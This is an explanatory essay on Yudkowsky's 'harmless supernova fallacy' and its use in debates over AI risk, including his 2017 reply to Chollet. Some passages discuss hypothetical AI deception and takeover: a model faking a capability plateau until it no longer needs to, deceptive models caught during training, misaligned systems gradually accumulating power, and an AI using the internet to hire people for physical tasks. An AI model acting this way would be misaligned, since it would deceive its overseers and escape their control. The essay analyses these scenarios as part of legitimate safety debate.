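# Yudkowsky's harmless supernova fallacy

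## What Yudkowsky's page says

The harmless supernova fallacy is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a family of bad arguments that something is safe. Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, illustrates it with a supernova, the explosion of a star. One of his mock arguments is that a supernova can't be infinitely energetic, since that would violate the laws of physics, so a flame-retardant jumpsuit will protect you. The premise is true, because every physical event releases a finite amount of energy. But a finite amount can be far more than a jumpsuit can stop, and the person making the argument never asks how large it is.

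Yudkowsky set the family out in Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy*, a page of a few hundred words on a reference site that has since closed. He defines it as a class of arguments that "can equally be used to argue that almost any physically real phenomenon" is harmless, manageable, safe or unimportant, supernovas included. Most of them, he adds, are varieties of two older fallacies, the false dichotomy and the continuum fallacy. He distinguishes six forms and gives each a label, a mock argument and a rebuttal in brackets. Shortened, the mock arguments are these:

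- Bounded, therefore harmless: a supernova's energy is finite, so a jumpsuit will do.
- Continuous, therefore harmless: temperature has no threshold where "super" hot begins, so we only need better versions of our heat-resistant materials.
- Varying, therefore harmless: some places will be cooler than others, so we should stand in one of those.
- Mundane, therefore harmless (Yudkowsky also calls it "straw superpower"): a supernova can't burn through time itself, so we'll be fine.
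- Precedented, therefore harmless: society already controls hydrogen bombs, which also make enormous heat by fusion, so it can control supernovas.
- Undefinable, therefore harmless: nobody can say exactly what "heat" is or when a shining sun becomes a supernova, so the whole worry is confused.

That is nearly all there is to it. The page is a list of mock arguments with short rebuttals. It isn't a parable about people who ignored a supernova, and the argument from precedent, which matters most in debates about new technology, is one form of six. Nor does Yudkowsky mention AI there. He made that application elsewhere, most explicitly in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he answered an essay by the deep-learning engineer François Chollet. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

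### Where the page came from

The jumpsuit example predates the page. Yudkowsky first used it in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral. He had met people who told him that a finite amount of sensory data puts a theoretical limit on what even the most intelligent mind can deduce about the world. He agreed that the limit exists but objected to their assumption that "the bound must be a reasonable-looking quantity on the scale I'm used to." He wrote that a supernova's power output is also bounded, but that he wouldn't advise facing one in a jumpsuit made of Nomex, the fabric used in racing drivers' suits.

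Arbital, the site that carried the later page, was also Yudkowsky's idea. Its lead developer, Alexei, recounts its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky proposed the project in the summer of 2014. Alexei turned it down after finding a "graveyard" of similar projects, but changed his mind in January 2015. The plan was to build a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain one concept and the software would arrange pages into a course suited to the reader. Arbital advertised tools for writing explanations together and pages that other authors could build on. Many people wanted to read such explanations, but very few wanted to write them. At the site's height, about a dozen regulars added pages each week. The team switched from explaining mathematics to hosting debates, then gave up on the first version in early 2017. Alexei spent the rest of that year on a second version,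 a kind of social network for bloggers, then closed the company and gave the software to MIRI.

The old site stayed online but was slow and closed to new accounts. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky started, moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong with MIRI's help. In their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), they estimated that Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words for Arbital, mostly on AI alignment. The supernova page is a very small part of that. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as Yudkowsky (2017), and it existed by 6 December of that year, when Yudkowsky quoted from it in his reply to Chollet.

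### The errors Yudkowsky names

Yudkowsky attaches four existing labels to his mock arguments. He files the bounded and mundane forms under false dichotomy and the continuous form under the continuum fallacy. He files the precedented form under reference class tennis, the noncentral fallacy and the continuum fallacy. He gives the varying and undefinable forms no label but says what is wrong with them.

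A false dichotomy treats two options as the only ones when others exist. Suppose a driver argues that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry because it hasn't collapsed. The driver assumes that every bridge is either collapsed or sound, and overlooks bridges that stand until something heavy crosses them. The two options in the jumpsuit argument are "infinite" and "harmless". Logic textbooks commonly cover this error, and no one person discovered it.

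The continuum fallacy is the inference that two states don't differ in any way that matters because a smooth range of states connects them. For example, a bather won't notice if a comfortable 38 °C bath warms by a tenth of a degree, and no single step of that size makes the bath dangerous. Yet three hundred such steps bring the water to 68 °C, which scalds skin almost at once. Greek philosophers raised the underlying puzzle when they asked which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, a question traditionally credited to Eubulides of Miletus in the fourth century BC. One doesn't need to solve this puzzle to know that a 68 °C bath is dangerous.

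*The central fallacy*, a later essay on the same theme, recounts that the blogger Scott Alexander introduced the noncentral fallacy in 2012, calling it the worst argument in the world. Someone commits the fallacy by judging an unusual member of a category as if it were a typical one. Alexander's example is the objection that Martin Luther King should not have a statue because he was a criminal. King was a criminal in the sense that he knowingly broke a law against protest marches. But people dislike criminals because the typical criminal is greedy and preys on the innocent, and neither was true of King.

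Most of Alexander's examples transfer blame from a category's typical members to an unusual one. Yudkowsky's mock argument makes the same mistake with reassurance. It is like arguing that tigers make good pets because tigers are cats and cats make good pets. Nobody reasons this way about tigers, because everyone knows what they are like. The error is harder to notice when the new member of the category is something nobody has encountered.

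Pointing out the pattern doesn't settle whether an argument is sound. *Defending the non central fallacy*, a reply to Alexander, reasonably demands that a critic also show how the argument stops convincing once it is laid out in that pattern. Some arguments are still convincing when laid out this way. For example, a leopard is a big cat and big cats kill people, so one should stay away from the leopard. This inference is good because leopards share the features that make other big cats dangerous.

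Reference class tennis is Yudkowsky's own phrase. A reference class is a group of cases whose record someone uses to predict a new case. For example, the owner of a planned café may group it with the businesses on a thriving street, while the bank may group it with restaurants run by beginners, many of which fail. They are playing reference class tennis if they keep answering each other with new classes and neither shows why a given class is the right one.

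Yudkowsky complained about the game in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The dispute was over the "Singularity", by which he meant explosive growth in machine intelligence. A LessWrong user called taw had grouped belief in it with other beliefs that a new world is coming, which by taw's count had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson put the event itself in a class with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each of those had brought faster growth, and Hanson projected that the next such change would make the economy double every week or two. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would predict a much larger change than people expect. Because the three classes gave three different forecasts, someone could say afterwards, whatever happened, that it had resembled one class and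 not the others.

Yudkowsky did not object to all prediction from past cases. He cites an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. Their record was a much better guide than their plans, and Yudkowsky would bet on it, because the new essay was as similar to the old ones as they were to each other, and presumably the same habits were at work every time. He objected to citing such results as support for a prediction about a case with four distant precedents, or none, and then declaring the discussion closed. Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to close it. He thought they really disagreed about which abstractions are well grounded, and that Yudkowsky's were not. That seems to describe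 the dispute correctly, and it implies that some reference classes can be better than others, though neither man has yet said why.

The label fits the supernova page somewhat loosely. Tennis implies an exchange between two sides, but only one side has argued in the mock argument about hydrogen bombs. The speaker has found a class that contains both bombs and supernovas and has assumed that this is enough. The label is also missing from the passage as Yudkowsky quoted it in December 2017. The version that MIRI published names only the noncentral fallacy and the continuum fallacy, and it has "category" where the present page has "class". The wording of the rebuttal is otherwise the same.

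### The shared logic

The six mock arguments share a form, in which X is the thing whose safety is in question and P is one of its properties, such as having finite energy.

1. X has property P.
2. Whatever has property P is harmless.
3. Therefore X is harmless.

People who argue this way state the first and third lines but not the second, which would sound absurd aloud. Yudkowsky tests the argument by replacing X with a supernova. A supernova has property P, so the second line implies that it is harmless. Since a supernova is not harmless, the second line is false, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow for X either.

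The supernova has to be a near one for this to work. Astronomers regularly watch stars explode in other galaxies and come to no harm. In the mock argument about variation the exploding star is evidently the Sun, since the speaker proposes to move to a part of the Earth farther away from it. (The real Sun has too little mass to end as a supernova.)

A defender might retreat from "whatever has P is harmless" to "most things that have P are harmless". One counterexample can't refute that, and for finite energy it is surely true. It doesn't help, though. Suppose that one unfamiliar phenomenon in ten is dangerous, and that someone then learns that a particular one has finite energy. All ten have finite energy, the dangerous one included, so the chance that this one is dangerous is still one in ten. In the terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the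 multiplier is

P(finite energy | dangerous) / P(finite energy | harmless) = 1 / 1 = 1,

and prior odds of 1 to 9 stay at 1 to 9. This gives a precise sense to the word "equally" in Yudkowsky's definition: a property that dangerous and harmless things share equally can't help anyone to tell them apart. Precedent is less clear-cut. Not everything resembles a hydrogen bomb, or resembles it in the same respects, so a likeness to something that society already controls might carry some information, and one has to ask how much.

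The other option is to narrow the second line until it is true. "Whatever is no hotter than a brief petrol fire is harmless to a person in a good jumpsuit" may well be correct. Yudkowsky allows such repairs, and in his reply to Chollet he asks anyone who relies on a true special case of a false general rule to spell out the special case. But to use the narrower premise, the speaker has to show that X is no hotter than a petrol fire, and once someone has measured that, pointing out that X has finite energy adds nothing.

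A reader commenting below the Arbital page questions whether any of this needed a name. To the reader, the list looks like a bundle of known fallacies, and it might be attacking a straw man, since Yudkowsky quotes nobody who commits them. The straw man complaint is fair to the page itself, though the 2008 story at least reports something people had said to Yudkowsky, and his reply to Chollet tests the charge against a named opponent's words. Most of the errors did already have names, but none of those names picks out what the six forms share, which is that each would also imply that a supernova is harmless.

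Catching someone in the fallacy removes one reason for thinking that X is safe, but doesn't show that X is dangerous. The jumpsuit argument is just as bad when applied to a candle, since the speaker still hasn't asked how hot the flame is, yet a person in a jumpsuit really is safe from a candle. Yudkowsky makes much the same point to Chollet: "an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument." If a manufacturer defends a new solvent by saying that nobody will inhale an infinite amount of it, the defence is worthless, but the solvent may still be fairly harmless. Finding out would require a toxicity test and an estimate of how much of it people will breathe.

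## Five arguments from limits, gradations, variation, ordinariness and vague definitions

### Bounded, therefore harmless

The jumpsuit argument relies on the premise that people can withstand anything finite. A sceptic could reason the same way about AI, arguing that computers obey the laws of physics, so their intelligence can't be infinite and people will always be able to keep them in check.

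Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and a real sceptic, is more careful. He argued against fears of superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost every mental task, in *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, published on Idle Words. He thinks intelligence probably has a natural limit, but he sees no reason to believe that people are near it. He says that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows which.

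Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to put a number on one part of the gap in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. They suppose that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. Even then, at a billion switches a second, the machine comes out ahead by a factor of

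10⁹ / (10² × 10³) = 10⁴.

At ten thousand times human speed, a year's thinking takes less than an hour. The thousand operations are a guess that they consider generous, not an estimate of what a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. The ten-thousandfold figure also covers only speed, not how to write the program or how much a fast thinker could get done while waiting for slow experiments. But it does refute the imaginary sceptic's argument, because a physical limit that allows a speedup of ten thousand times is no reason to feel safe.

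The argument would be sound if the limit lay close to human ability, but in some tasks it clearly doesn't. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the best chess program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A gap of that size predicts that the program wins 98.8 per cent of the time. The paper also reports finding no principled reason why AI should stop improving once it matches the best humans. In Go, according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Games have clear rules and quick feedback, though, so these cases can't rule out a low ceiling in other tasks.

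Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson looked for such ceilings in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, and they found one in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error of size ε grows as εe^(λt), it reaches the size a at which a forecast becomes useless after a time

t = (1/λ) ln(a/ε).

Better measurement extends a forecast very little, because the forecast's range grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If errors doubled every day, instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson note that detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. They suspect that parts of human behaviour are chaotic too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

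This argument is much better than the one about the jumpsuit because it identifies a particular limit and where it lies. It still needs the premise that a dangerous AI would have to make long-range predictions of chaotic things. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that people can't forecast next month's weather either, so they build houses that cope with whatever comes. Another commenter imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever people, each running at a hundred times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than humanity is now.

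### Continuous, therefore harmless

The speaker who wants better heat-resistant materials assumes that a method that works at one point on a continuous scale can always be extended to the next. But no known solid stays solid much above 4,000 °C at ordinary pressure, and the Sun's surface is about 5,500 °C, so no known material would stay solid there even though temperature varies continuously.

Yampolskiy (2021) collects common arguments for scepticism in *AI Risk Skepticism*. One is that a "soft takeoff", in which AI takes years to rise to superintelligence, is more likely, so people will have time to prepare. He answers that nobody knows how fast the takeoff will be and that it is prudent to be ready for the worst. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but the step from "gradual" to "time to prepare" should also be examined, because a serious argument supports it.

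OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives a version of that argument. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can. Partly because of that expectation, it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 out of caution. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and it says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. So it releases each system, watches how people use and misuse it, and adjusts. This argument avoids the continuum fallacy because it adds the premise that each system will teach people what they need to know before the next one arrives. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

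Jan Kulveit explains why that premise might hold in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). If AI improves continuously, there will be systems between the harmless and the deadly, including some that try to deceive people and are bad at it. A model won't go from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in a single training step, so developers who keep testing for deception during training get more than one try at catching it. They can study a model that is still bad at deception and perhaps use it to help control its successors. But Kulveit warns that "continuity does not imply safety".

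The most obvious difficulty is that continuous progress can be fast. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number measures an AI's ability, that it doubles every T months, and that the first clear warning comes at a quarter of the dangerous level. Two doublings remain, so people have 2T months to respond. Progress is equally smooth whether ability doubles every eight months or every week, but people have sixteen months to respond in the first case and two weeks in the second. A commenter asked Kulveit about an extreme case in which an AI goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that sensible developers would still notice and stop. Someone else objected that an AI might fake a plateau at about human level until it was strong enough not to need to.

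DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that AI's general abilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but it explicitly makes no assumption about how fast they will rise in calendar time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could increase sharply, and abilities that rise smoothly with effort could rise abruptly over time. The paper concludes that AI would then have to do much of the safety work as well. Its approach can tolerate a few surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

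As evidence, they also note that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve the same thing, because progress there is the sum of many small advances. Ordinary increases in scale haven't tended to produce sudden leaps on broad tests of ability, and a model almost never goes from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct on a narrow task in one round of scaling. This is decent support for the claim that warnings will come, but it doesn't show that they will come early enough or that anyone will act on them.

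OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, that is, getting it to do what people intend. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a writer for MIRI, points out that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve that problem, or how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophic level is lower, AI will reach it first, even if progress is smooth. The response also notes that OpenAI expects a few years of AI to change the world more than the last five centuries did, which would be hard to manage however predictable it was.

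Control also has to keep up. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If the first term grows faster than the second, the gap widens without any jump. They admit that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, and that a widening gap may still leave a margin of safety.

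According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought that OpenAI's page tilted the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company with that rule could receive many warnings without stopping for any of them, because early warnings are hardly ever incontrovertible.

The researcher Paul Christiano is a leading defender of the continuous view. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reports that he expected the world to have very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI, probably with years in between. He never took this to mean that AI would be safe, and described a gradual disaster in which slightly misaligned systems accumulate power. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).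 According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Varying, therefore harmless

Temperatures near a supernova do vary from place to place. The speaker in the mock argument assumes that somewhere nearby must therefore be cool enough to survive in, an assumption that is easy to check.

According to NASA's *2012*, a page against rumours that the world would end that year, a supernova releases as much energy as the Sun does in its entire lifetime. That is about 10⁴⁴ joules. (A collapsing star releases around a hundred times more as neutrinos, but these mostly pass straight through matter.) Imagine such an explosion in the Sun's place, with the energy spreading evenly in all directions. At a distance r it covers a sphere of area 4πr². The Earth is 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun,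 so each square metre facing the blast receives

10⁴⁴ / (4π × (1.496 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ joules.

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 joules per square metre each second, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ a year. The explosion therefore delivers about 8 billion years of sunlight. The same sum for other distances gives:

| Distance from the explosion | Joules per square metre | Equivalent in sunlight at Earth |
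|---|---|---|
| Earth's distance from the Sun | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 billion years |
| Neptune's distance (30 times as far) | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ | 9 million years |
| 50 light-years | 3.6 × 10⁷ | 7 hours |
| 160 light-years | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 40 minutes |

The speaker proposed moving to a part of the Earth farther from the Sun. The far side is about 12,700 kilometres farther away, which weakens the blast by less than 0.02 per cent. The planet would be in the way, but it would intercept well over a hundred times the energy needed to blow it apart against its own gravity. Even moving to Neptune, which would cut the dose by a factor of 900, would make no practical difference.

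At 50 light-years a supernova's heat is trivial, but its X-rays and gamma rays could damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from the Sun's ultraviolet light. NASA says a supernova has to be within 50 light-years to do this, while Scientific American's *Don't Panic—At Least, Not about a Nearby Supernova* puts the limit at about 160. The star system IK Pegasi, 150 light-years away, lies between the two figures, but it probably won't explode for millions of years and will have moved much farther away by then. Spica, the nearest massive star that is likely to explode, is about 250 light-years away. So "it is too far away" is a sound argument for not worrying about supernovas, because it rests on comparing a star's distance with the distance at which harm begins. The conclusion holds even though the sources disagree about the second distance by a factor of three.

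An optimist might argue that people can stay in charge of AI by relying on whatever it does badly, since machines will be brilliant at some things and clumsy at others. The argument fails if the machines' worst skills are still good enough to do harm, or if doing harm doesn't require those skills. The DeepMind researchers make a sounder version of the argument in their condition that sudden improvements be "not too general". They argue that if an AI leaps ahead at only one thing, its other abilities will probably hold it back in real tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, writing on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. Neither view can be right in general, because the answer depends on the task. An AI that can find holes in software but can't run a factory may be very dangerous to a bank and no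 threat to a rival car maker.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people vary in where they live and in their circumstances, and that some might adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. They reasonably ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why the scattered survivors would die too, but they don't infer that AI can't cause extinction.

### Mundane, therefore harmless

Someone who says that a supernova can't sear through time is refuting a claim that no astronomer makes, which is why Yudkowsky also calls this form "straw superpower". The false premise is that only a miraculous power could be deadly. Someone could argue in the same way that a superintelligence won't be able to read minds or break the laws of physics, so it will be just another computer program.

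Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI needn't become conscious, hate its creators or set out to destroy them to be dangerous. A badly specified goal, a malicious user or a careless company could each do great harm through a system that hates nobody, and such a system needn't surpass people at everything to escape their control. Popular stories in which a machine does become conscious and turn on its creators supply a straw superpower that is easy to doubt.

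Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ordinary advantages have been enough in the past, since groups of humans have repeatedly used relatively small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. It shows that conquest doesn't require magic, but it is weaker evidence of how much cleverness alone can achieve, because the Spaniards in Mexico were also helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

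Cegłowski has a better argument that intelligence isn't all-powerful. Stephen Hawking was vastly more intelligent than a cat, but he couldn't have made an unwilling cat get into its carrier. An AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to talk people into doing what it wanted. Cegłowski adds that Australian troops with machine guns failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s, although the troops were far more intelligent.

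The cat argument claims that the AI would lack an ordinary ability, physical action, and this claim can be checked. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy, because software can trade shares, send emails and hire people, including someone to put a cat into a carrier. The point about hiring seems only partly right to me. As for the emus, repeated contests favour the side that learns faster, and people who once chased rats with clubs now use poison and birth control.

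The people an AI hires can refuse, or can notice what they are helping to do, but how often they would is an open question. To make the mundane form a sound argument, a sceptic would have to show that every route to serious harm requires an ability that the AI lacks and can't get from others.

### Undefinable, therefore harmless

The last mock argument, about the meaning of "heat", falsely assumes that a thing can't hurt anyone until someone has defined it. There is a sharp physical distinction between a shining star and an exploding one, but in a note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky declines to rely on it, because an ordinary fire can burn people who have trouble defining "super" and "hot".

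In his talk, Cegłowski makes what he calls the argument from wooly definitions. He complains that "general intelligence" is a slippery term that can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or the ability to make correct predictions, depending on the context. Without a definition, he says, nobody knows whether intelligence is a quantity that one can maximise. He adds that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter mind might be crippled by despair.

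This resembles the mock argument, but Cegłowski draws a more modest conclusion. He is attacking a chain of reasoning that leads to disaster, and a chain of reasoning can indeed break if a word changes its meaning halfway along. Consider an invented example:

1. A program that gets better at designing AI becomes more intelligent.
2. Whatever becomes more intelligent gets better at persuading people.
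3. Therefore a program that gets better at designing AI gets better at persuading people.

If "intelligent" means skill at design in the first line and social understanding in the second, the conclusion doesn't follow.

MIRI's reply to Cegłowski distinguishes equivocation from mere vagueness. A vague word has unclear boundaries, but it can keep the same meaning throughout an argument. To check whether it does, we can restate the argument without the word and see whether it still holds. Without the word "intelligence", MIRI argues roughly that the abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators evolved to solve quite different problems, so some problem-solving abilities must be very general. It adds that such abilities help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts, and that machines with these abilities would be easier to copy and improve than brains are.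 Every step can be challenged, especially the one from human abilities to machine abilities, but a better definition of "intelligence" wouldn't settle those challenges, because they concern brains and machines.

Cegłowski's own opening story suggests another reason not to take comfort from vague concepts. In 1945 American physicists calculated that the first atomic bomb test couldn't set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski says they could be confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody can do the same calculation for a poorly understood kind of mind, which makes it equally hard to prove that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

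In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the safe uncertainty fallacy as the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. This is easy to confuse with the undefinable form of the harmless supernova fallacy, in which someone rejects the question by saying, for example, that "superintelligence" is too ill-defined to discuss. Someone who commits the safe uncertainty fallacy understands the question and admits to having no idea of the answer, but then acts as though the answer were reassuring.

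Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody could foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. Alexander argues that unpredictability does not imply safety. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would not know what it was going to do, and their ignorance would not reassure them.

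He then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have meant. Perhaps extinction is only one of, say, a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a probability of about 1 per cent. But someone could list another hundred harmless possibilities, such as the aliens being scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, and the calculated risk would halve although nobody had learned anything new about the ship. Or perhaps people should treat any danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors who announced early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, when there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

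Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is to assign a probability of 50 per cent, which has much the same problem as the list of a hundred outcomes. "The ship kills everyone" gets a half if the only alternative is "it doesn't", but a third if the alternatives are "it kills some people" and "it kills nobody". Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, and estimates the chance of extinction at 33 per cent on other grounds. But the problem suggests that complete ignorance can't justify a particular probability, whether high or low.

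Alexander is also not entirely fair to Cowen. "It'll be fine" is Alexander's paraphrase. Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility and concludes that society should "take the plunge". Besides ignorance, he gives the reason that people went ahead with fire and the printing press without knowing where they would lead, and the results were good on the whole. His case therefore depends on whether AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.

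## Yudkowsky's use of the fallacy against François Chollet

The reader who commented on the Arbital page that they suspected a straw man also suggested quoting prominent people committing the fallacy. The reader wrote that this might offend them but was one of the best ways to show that the fallacy matters. In a 2017 reply published by MIRI, Yudkowsky quoted an essay by François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. He goes through the essay passage by passage and invokes the fallacy four times.

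Chollet had argued that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. The idea of such an explosion dates from 1965. As Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same. This process of AI improving AI is now called recursive self-improvement.

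Yudkowsky says he is only testing whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

### Chollet's essay

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a brain in a jar that someone could improve without limit. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, and infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks humans and octopuses are each specialized for their own way of life, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language and that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world.

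Chollet concludes that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. Civilisation has been using these to improve itself for thousands of years, and he says its progress has been roughly linear. He argues that a superhuman AI would be one more component of this system, and the other components would hold it back.

Yudkowsky replies that the no free lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no patterns to learn. The real world has patterns, and some learners can pick up many more of them than others. For example, humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, even though neither evolved to do so.

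### The four charges

The first passage that Yudkowsky labels as the fallacy is about experience. Chollet writes that tuning an agent's brain can't raise its intelligence arbitrarily, just as speeding up the conveyor belt can't raise a factory's output. He says the agent's body and surroundings have to develop along with its mind. Yudkowsky agrees that any general learner needs some experience, but objects that it may not need much, and that getting it might take three days instead of three decades. He suggests that inferring that this need must slow an AI down a lot is the bounded form of the fallacy.

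His discussion of the theorem includes a case in which the amount is small. Laplace's rule of succession is a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. After nine heads and three tails, the rule gives 10/14, or 71 per cent. After 146 heads and 54 tails, it gives 147/202, or 73 per cent, and performs as well as a predictor built for that coin.

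Yudkowsky's charge is fair, because Chollet never says how much experience an AI would need. But both of Yudkowsky's examples involve experience that can be gained quickly. Coin flips take little time, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed human players. It could do this because a computer can simulate a game of Go in moments. A computer can't simulate a drug trial that quickly. The examples show that an AI can sometimes need little experience, but they don't show that this holds for the tasks that matter.

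In the second passage, Chollet writes that people's ability to solve problems lies mainly in their collective tools and has been improving for a long time. He says better brains will not change this qualitatively, "no more than any previous intelligence-enhancing technology." Yudkowsky responds only by quoting the mock argument about hydrogen bombs.

The comparison fits the end of Chollet's passage. Printing and computers helped people to think, but people still had to decide what to investigate and make sense of the results. An AI that designs AI might take over that work too, so the history of earlier tools isn't enough to establish that nothing fundamental will change. But Chollet also supports his claim by arguing that brains were never much of a bottleneck in designing AI. Calling the passage a precedent argument doesn't refute this, so Yudkowsky has to answer it separately.

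Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems are everywhere. Chollet lists manufacturing robots that make better manufacturing robots, empires whose size helps them conquer more, and investors whose money earns more money. None of these has grown explosively, so he sees no reason to expect AI to do so. Yudkowsky replies that some feedback loops run much faster than others, and gives the cascade of neutrons in a nuclear weapon as an example.

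Positive feedback loops can produce enormously different rates of growth. Money invested at 7 per cent a year doubles in about ten years. In a fission bomb, each splitting atom causes about two more to split roughly ten nanoseconds later, so eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second, which is enough to split about a kilogram of uranium. In a power reactor, each splitting atom causes on average just one more to split, and the output stays level. All three contain a positive feedback loop, so knowing that AI has one too is almost no help in predicting whether it will explode. A prediction would require knowing how strong the loop is and how quickly it repeats. Neither Chollet's list nor Yudkowsky's bomb example includes these figures for AI.

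Yudkowsky's last charge is the weakest. Chollet argues that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts will become bottlenecks, and opposing forces will arise and "squash it". Yudkowsky replies that clever agents often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200. He grants that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms, but writes that it would be the bounded form of the fallacy to say these limits mean there is no reason to worry.

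Chollet argues that bottlenecks will stop an AI long before it runs out of atoms, which is different from arguing that any limit at all would make it harmless. He can be faulted for not showing that they will, since he says "inevitably" but gives only a few examples. That criticism is about missing evidence, however, and has little to do with the jumpsuit argument.

The exchange resolves part of the reader's complaint, because Chollet is a prominent engineer and does commit the error in places, in his own words. But he was arguing that there won't be an intelligence explosion, not that AI is harmless, so the label fits only because Yudkowsky's definition also covers arguments that something is manageable or unimportant. Yudkowsky could also have made his best points without the label, by asking how much experience an AI needs and how fast its feedback loop runs, so the reader can still doubt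 that the collection needed a name.

### External tools and linear progress

Chollet proposes a mechanism, that intelligence lies mostly in tools and culture, and Yudkowsky gives several separate replies to it. He argues that an AI could have tools too, connected to it far more directly than a book or a keyboard is to a person. He also points out that people had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, in books and schools, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without studying any of their games. If a lone system can never get much further than civilisation has, Go and chess are exceptions, and Chollet would have to explain why designing AI isn't another.

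In a third reply, Yudkowsky argues that human brains combine badly, citing a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who planned their moves together in an online forum. These examples refute the general rule, but only for board games, which have clear rules and quick feedback.

To test Chollet's claim about brains, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guesses that AI research might then go fifty times as fast, because they would choose smaller, quicker experiments. A simple formula shows what this guess requires. If w is the share of research time that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for computers, the speedup is

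1 / (w + (1 − w)/1000).

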